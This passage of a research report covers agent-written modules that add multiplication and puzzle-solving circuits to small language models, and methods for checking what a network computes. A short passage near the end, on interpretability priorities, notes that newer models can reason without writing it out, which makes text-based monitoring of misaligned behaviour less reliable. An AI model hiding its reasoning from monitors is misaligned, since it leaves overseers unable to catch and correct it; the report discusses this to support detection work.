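- In "Boolean expressions", the model evaluates formulas such as "not (True and False)". One module works through the parentheses level by level.

The next table compares the modules in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a LoRA for each task. The reworded problems use different sentence structures as well as different names.

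| Task | Modules | Modules, reworded | LoRA | LoRA, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven objects | 99.2% | 92.7% | 80.9% | 28.5% |
| Web of lies | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 55.8% |
| Navigate | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| Boolean expressions | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Multiplication, 13 to 20 digits | 100% | – | 0.5% | – |

The LoRAs learned most of the puzzles in their usual form, so the agent's main advantages were in multiplication, longer tracking problems and reworded puzzles. The comparison on reworded problems slightly favors the modules, because some of the agents knew what kinds of rewording to expect.

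Putting five modules into one copy of Qwen raised its overall BIG-Bench Hard score from 19.95 to 41.05. Qwen2.5-7B, a related model with more than four times as many weights, scores about 35. Putting four modules into Gemma raised its score from 10.25 to 32.86.

The gains come entirely from the six tasks the modules cover, three of which are versions of the tracking puzzle. Qwen's results on the other 18 tasks didn't change. The overall score is the average over all 24 tasks, each scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. Going from guessing to perfect answers on six tasks would therefore add 6/24 × 100 = 25 points. Qwen could already do some of the six, so the most it could gain was about 21.4 points, and it gained 21.1.

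### Side effects and failures

The combined models gave the same next-token probabilities as their host models on Wikipedia text, and the same answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests. These comparisons used the host models at 32-bit precision. Switching the models from their usual 16-bit precision to 32-bit changed the most likely next token at about 2% of positions, a much larger effect than that of the modules.

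Single modules were less reliable than the combined models, for which Rivadeneira Quintero had selected the best modules. Four of the 45 modules for multiplication and the puzzles failed the test for side effects. One of the four changed the most likely next token at 44 of every 10,000 positions, and another lowered the score on a test of following instructions by 2.2 percentage points. Five of the 50 planned sessions produced no module within the 12-hour limit, despite using only 10 to 19 of their 50 passes.

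The modules also depend on the form of the question. The gates for the puzzles open on the fixed instructions and examples that precede each benchmark question, so the prompt effectively selects the module. An early tracking module made no errors when names and single words changed, but when the sentence structure changed, it scored only 31% with three objects, slightly worse than guessing.

Some later modules still had this weakness. Gemma's combined model scored 78.3% on reworded "navigate" problems. It got every problem right when the person always faced forward, but only 57.7% right when there were turns, which add more to keep track of. The questions are yes-or-no, so 57.7% is little better than guessing.

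Even a module that works perfectly may not help much with practical problems. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an external calculator that always added and subtracted correctly, but the model's accuracy on word problems with large numbers rose only from 23.5% to 28.25%. Sah's compiled circuits had brought similarly small gains on ordinary word problems.

Hardware can also affect whether the modules work. Rivadeneira Quintero tested them on one type of graphics processor with fixed software. On a laptop, three of the five multiplication modules for Qwen had no effect on an example they had solved before, and the model gave its original wrong answer.

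### Fitting several modules into one model

Two modules that each work alone can still interfere with each other, because both write to the same residual stream. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore added a module to a combined model only if doing so changed no answers on the practice problems of any module involved. Rivadeneira Quintero adopted this rule after the incident in which a module switched on at every line break.

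In Qwen, one module for each task passed this check. In Gemma, no multiplication module worked with the tracking modules. Either the multiplication module lost some of its own correct answers, or the answers to the tracking puzzles changed, so Gemma's combined model has only four modules and can't multiply long numbers.

The number of module pairs that could conflict also grows quickly, from 10 with five modules to 4,950 with 100. Gates reduce the problem, since two modules can't disturb each other if they never switch on for the same text. But a task that needs both multiplication and tracking would require both modules to be on, so they could still interfere.

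### How much the agent worked out by itself

For multiplication, tracking and "web of lies", the agent had a manual from earlier development sessions. The manual described the algorithm, the positions in the prompt that could serve as triggers, and mistakes to avoid. The results on these tasks therefore show that an agent can reliably turn a documented design into weights, but not that it can discover the design.

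For "navigate" and "Boolean expressions", the manual contained only a description of what the module had to compute and general advice about gates and side effects. The agent produced a module in 17 of 20 sessions, and the modules averaged 100% on the sealed test in each model. This is the best evidence so far that a description in words can be enough to add a new multi-step computation to a language model.

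Both tasks have short, well-known algorithms, though, and a capable coding agent could presumably write either as an ordinary program in minutes. The hard part was connecting the algorithm to the host model, which meant finding out how the model represented words and positions and returning the answer in a form the model could use. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this for a task with no known algorithm, and Astra's results with handwritten digits suggest it would be much harder. The hosts were also small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

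### Repairing, adding and changing

To check that the modules added something new, Rivadeneira Quintero first tested what the hosts could already do. An ability counted as absent only if the model stayed within five percentage points of guessing when it answered directly, when it wrote out its steps, and when the prompt explained the algorithm. By this standard, tracking was absent in Qwen2.5-1.5B but "web of lies" was not, because the model got about 50% of the answers right directly and up to 84% with a chain of thought. On that task, the module let the model do in a single forward pass a computation it could already do in writing.

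Even when a module gives the host an ability it lacked, it doesn't change how the host computes. If someone asks for a product in a form the gate doesn't detect, Qwen still uses its original method and gets long multiplications wrong. Correcting that method would mean finding the parts of the network that carry it out, working out which ones other tasks also need, and changing the rest. A module avoids this by adding a separate circuit that takes over when its trigger is present.

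Astra's repair of the driving controller comes closer to changing an existing computation. The car had to back up before it could jump over an obstacle, and the trained network failed at this in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in one edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. However, the evidence is limited to one edit to one network with 172,000 weights.

Researchers are now trying similar edits in language models. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) lets a model edit its own weights and also tests it on repairing a damaged copy of itself. Such a repair restores a computation that already existed, so it doesn't require designing a new one. Rivadeneira Quintero also mentions a project in which an agent wrote three-digit addition into the existing weights of GPT-2 Small. That edit used no separate module, but it was still meant to add a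 skill rather than correct the steps of one the model already had.

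## Checking that a network computes what was specified

The agent-written addition modules solved every sealed test problem, although an unusually long carry can break them. A perfect score mainly puts an upper bound on the error rate for inputs like those in the test. If a network makes no errors on n random problems, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 correct answers put it below about 0.1%. A perfect score doesn't show which computation produced the answers, because two computations may differ only on inputs that the test is unlikely to contain. To tell them apart, researchers can choose inputs on which the two differ or change something inside the network.

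### Longer inputs

The easiest check is to test inputs longer than any in training. A network that memorised its training answers should fail, and so should one that learned a separate rule for each position. Success rules out these explanations but reveals little else about the circuit. A network that adds 30-digit numbers correctly may still fail at 31 digits, and because many procedures for addition work at every length, success doesn't show which one the network uses.

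### Deleting parts of the network

Ablation replaces the output of part of the network with an uninformative value. To test whether a suspected circuit is necessary for an ability, researchers can ablate it and see whether the ability disappears. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they can ablate everything else and see whether the ability remains.

The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input, and the next neuron activates only if its total input exceeds 4. Replacing the 5 with zero, called zero ablation, breaks the network, so the first neuron looks essential. Replacing it with the neuron's value on another input, called resampling, changes nothing, so the neuron looks irrelevant. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in language models where the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the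 same neurons. Resampling is usually the better test of a computation because it removes only the information a part carries about the input.

Deleting a large part of any network does some damage, so the test also needs a comparison with random deletions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) deleted a circuit for a multiple-choice task from late versions of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights. Accuracy fell from 93–98% to 28–30%, but deleting the same number of random parts also lowered it to 38–63%. For a smaller version of the circuit, random deletions did as much damage as deleting the circuit.

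Even a clear result shows only that a part matters, not what it does. The part might hold an intermediate value, the final answer, or a constant that later layers need. Other parts of the network can also compensate, hiding some of the damage.

### Swapping intermediate values

Interchange interventions test what a part of the network represents by replacing its activation on one input with its activation on another. Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer. A high success rate is stronger evidence than an ablation result, because the network has to respond correctly to a specific new value instead of failing.

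Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own neurons, so researchers usually have to search for it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard method, which rotates the internal vectors of both runs into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates the vectors back. Gradient descent finds the rotation for which the swaps work best, but a high score is weaker evidence when this search has more freedom.

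For example, suppose a network adds a, b and c by calculating b + c first. One of its layers holds the three numbers (a, b + c, c), and the next layer adds the first two. Someone claims that the network calculates a + b first, and tests this with the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6:

1. The layer holds (1, 5, 3) in the first run and (4, 11, 6) in the second.
2. The tester translates each vector by replacing its first entry with first + second − third, which equals a + b. This gives (3, 5, 3) and (9, 11, 6).
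3. Swapping the first entry turns (3, 5, 3) into (9, 5, 3).
4. Translating back gives 9 − 5 + 3 = 7 for the first entry, so the layer now holds (7, 5, 3).
5. The network outputs 7 + 5 = 12. The claim predicts the same answer, 9 + 3 = 12.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the claim gets a perfect score even though the translation does that addition and the network never adds just a and b. No rotation of these three numbers can pass the test, so the usual restriction to rotations gives the correct result here. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even exact agreement on all swaps doesn't establish where in the network a variable is represented.

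### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if testers may use any reversible translation, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as all texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
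- Every layer can still lead to every possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match them to the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

Since every input produces a different vector in each layer, the translation can work like an enormous lookup table. For each swap, it supplies a vector that makes the later layers output whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

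Such translations can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's intermediate variable was the order of the names. When the translation was an eight-layer network, even Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, gave the predicted answer on almost every swap. Linear translations came close to this only in the fully trained model.

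However, the nonlinear translation failed when tested on names that hadn't appeared during the search. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this kind of generalisation as the main test of an explanation. The paper accepts that an unrestricted match gives real control over the network in principle. But a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. A translation that has little to do with how the network uses its vectors is unlikely to do this.

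This is also an argument for linear translations, since later layers can easily read information in linear form. According to the paper, there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do store some sequences that way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter, allowing only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. These restrictions are reasonable, but nobody has proved them right for every network.

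Specifying a circuit in advance avoids much of the problem. Compilers and interchange intervention training both assign each variable a location in the network, so the tester doesn't need to search for a translation that works.

### Several circuits for the same answer

Knowing where one circuit is doesn't rule out another that does the same job. Take a network for XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose half of the network computes

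max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a),

which amounts to "a without b, or b without a". The other half computes

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1),

or "at least one, but not both". The network adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. Each half gives every answer correctly with the other half deleted, so both pass the test for sufficiency, and neither passes the test for necessity.

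In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, checked every possible circuit in it, and found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. Each of these circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. Interchange interventions didn't identify a unique explanation either. Both algorithms they tested matched the network perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

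The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because that left less spare capacity.

Results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits from different reasonable choices of method weren't interchangeable, so an analyst's choices could change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

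Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. Such explanations often aren't good enough for changing a computation. Someone who edits one half of the XOR network may see no effect because the other half still gives the old answer.

### How many tests are enough

Researchers usually try a few thousand swaps and report the average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a margin of error that remains valid when researchers watch the results come in. If they fix the number of tests in advance, they need

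n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests to estimate a success rate to within ε, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ = 5%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445.

This formula isn't valid if researchers keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good, since every check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% among all possible checks. The first gets about 3%, the second about 0.8%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. Another method, which accounts for how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on a circuit in GPT-2 Small.

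Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. To keep the average fair, they give less weight to results from the kinds of swap they oversampled. If they try one kind four times as often as planned, each result of that kind counts a quarter as much.

The guarantee covers only the chosen mix of inputs and swaps. A circuit may pass when each variable is swapped with a probability of 10% but fail when the probability is 50%. Rare failures can also remain, since a success rate of at least 99% allows up to one failure in every hundred swaps.

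### Proofs over a limited set of inputs

If a network has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them can prove that it computes what was specified. Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 input pairs, but addition of two numbers of up to six digits has a trillion. For larger sets, researchers can instead calculate bounds on the outputs. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.2, a neuron that computes max(0, x − y) must output a value between 0.2 and 0.5. Programs called verifiers calculate such bounds through a whole network.

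Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to compare a network with a circuit inside it. They feed the same input to both and fix everything outside the circuit at constant values. The verifier then tries to prove that

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of some chosen examples. Another version keeps the examples fixed and lets the values outside the circuit vary over everything they could be for a whole range of inputs. This removes the arbitrary choice of a replacement value that makes ablation hard to interpret.

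They also prove that their circuits contain no unnecessary parts, although "unnecessary" can mean several things. In one example, a network combines six parts with XOR, and its output always equals the input x₂. The first part computes x₂, and the second and third both compute x₁. These three parts form a circuit that gives the right answer, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works.

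Stronger guarantees require more calls to the verifier. For a network with N parts, finding a circuit with at least one indispensable part takes about log₂ N calls, and finding one in which every part is indispensable can take about N². With 1,000 parts, the first takes about 10 calls and the second up to a million, and each call can be slow. The experiments used image networks that are standard in verification research, not language models.

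A proof of this kind guarantees that the circuit and the network agree near the chosen examples, so the circuit reproduces any errors the network makes there. Sah's proof about rounding guarantees that the compiled circuits compute carries correctly at 32-bit precision, but not that the host model will pass them the right digits.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Checking would be easier if networks had simpler circuits to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to achieve this by training transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

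They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

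Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would classify long nested lists as simple ones. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability, but a test set of short lists wouldn't have revealed it.

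Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. Training still determines which circuit forms, as the flawed bracket counter shows.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

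Later work has extended the approach:

- *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable function on their own, far more than in ordinary models.
- *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights, up to 90% of them zero, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs.
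- *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from image transformers after training. This made their circuits slightly larger, so sparsity seems to help only if the network learns with it.
- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains an ordinary model so that a behaviour depends on a more concentrated circuit. On the task of naming the recipient, the circuit alone typically reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the original model.

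### What is possible in large models

Large models pack more concepts into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. With three concepts in two dimensions, the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, and writing 1 for one concept also writes −0.5 for each of the others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the misleading connections that result. Two components can have a strong weight between them even though they are never active on the same text. This makes it hard to read weights like a program, even in the one-layer transformer studied in the paper.

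Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work, but now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and to investigate its causes afterwards. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to catch such behaviour, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity are therefore more urgent. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

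The J++ lens converts a layer's residual stream into a list of concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it shows the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. For a question about the capital of the country where gelato originated, such a tool could show whether "Italy" appears before the answer. Showing that later layers use "Italy" would still require an interchange intervention.

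Other researchers are more optimistic about detailed accounts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that single MLP neurons are simple enough to describe briefly, and that such descriptions can predict when a neuron will respond. If this holds widely, circuits would be easier to find, though researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

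### Whether a circuit survives further training

Some learned circuits persist when the training data changes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads performed induction before and after the switch. This was a mild test, since the two collections are similar.

The OLMo model changed more. For most of its training, the necessity of its circuit for naming the recipient (how much the model depends on that circuit) was 50–70%. It fell to 9–13% after a final stage of training on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. The model's accuracy on the task also changed during training, so the drop may not reflect a change in the circuit alone.

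The type of training also affects how much of the original circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers. At the best performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit than fine-tuning had.

These circuits all came from training, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of a circuit written by a compiler or an AI agent. The gates on the agent's modules should give some protection. While a gate is at zero, the gradient for the module's weights is also zero, so training on unrelated text can change them only through weight decay. But the same training can change how the host model represents digits or the words that open the gate. The module could then misread its input even if its weights hadn't changed,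 so freezing them wouldn't help.
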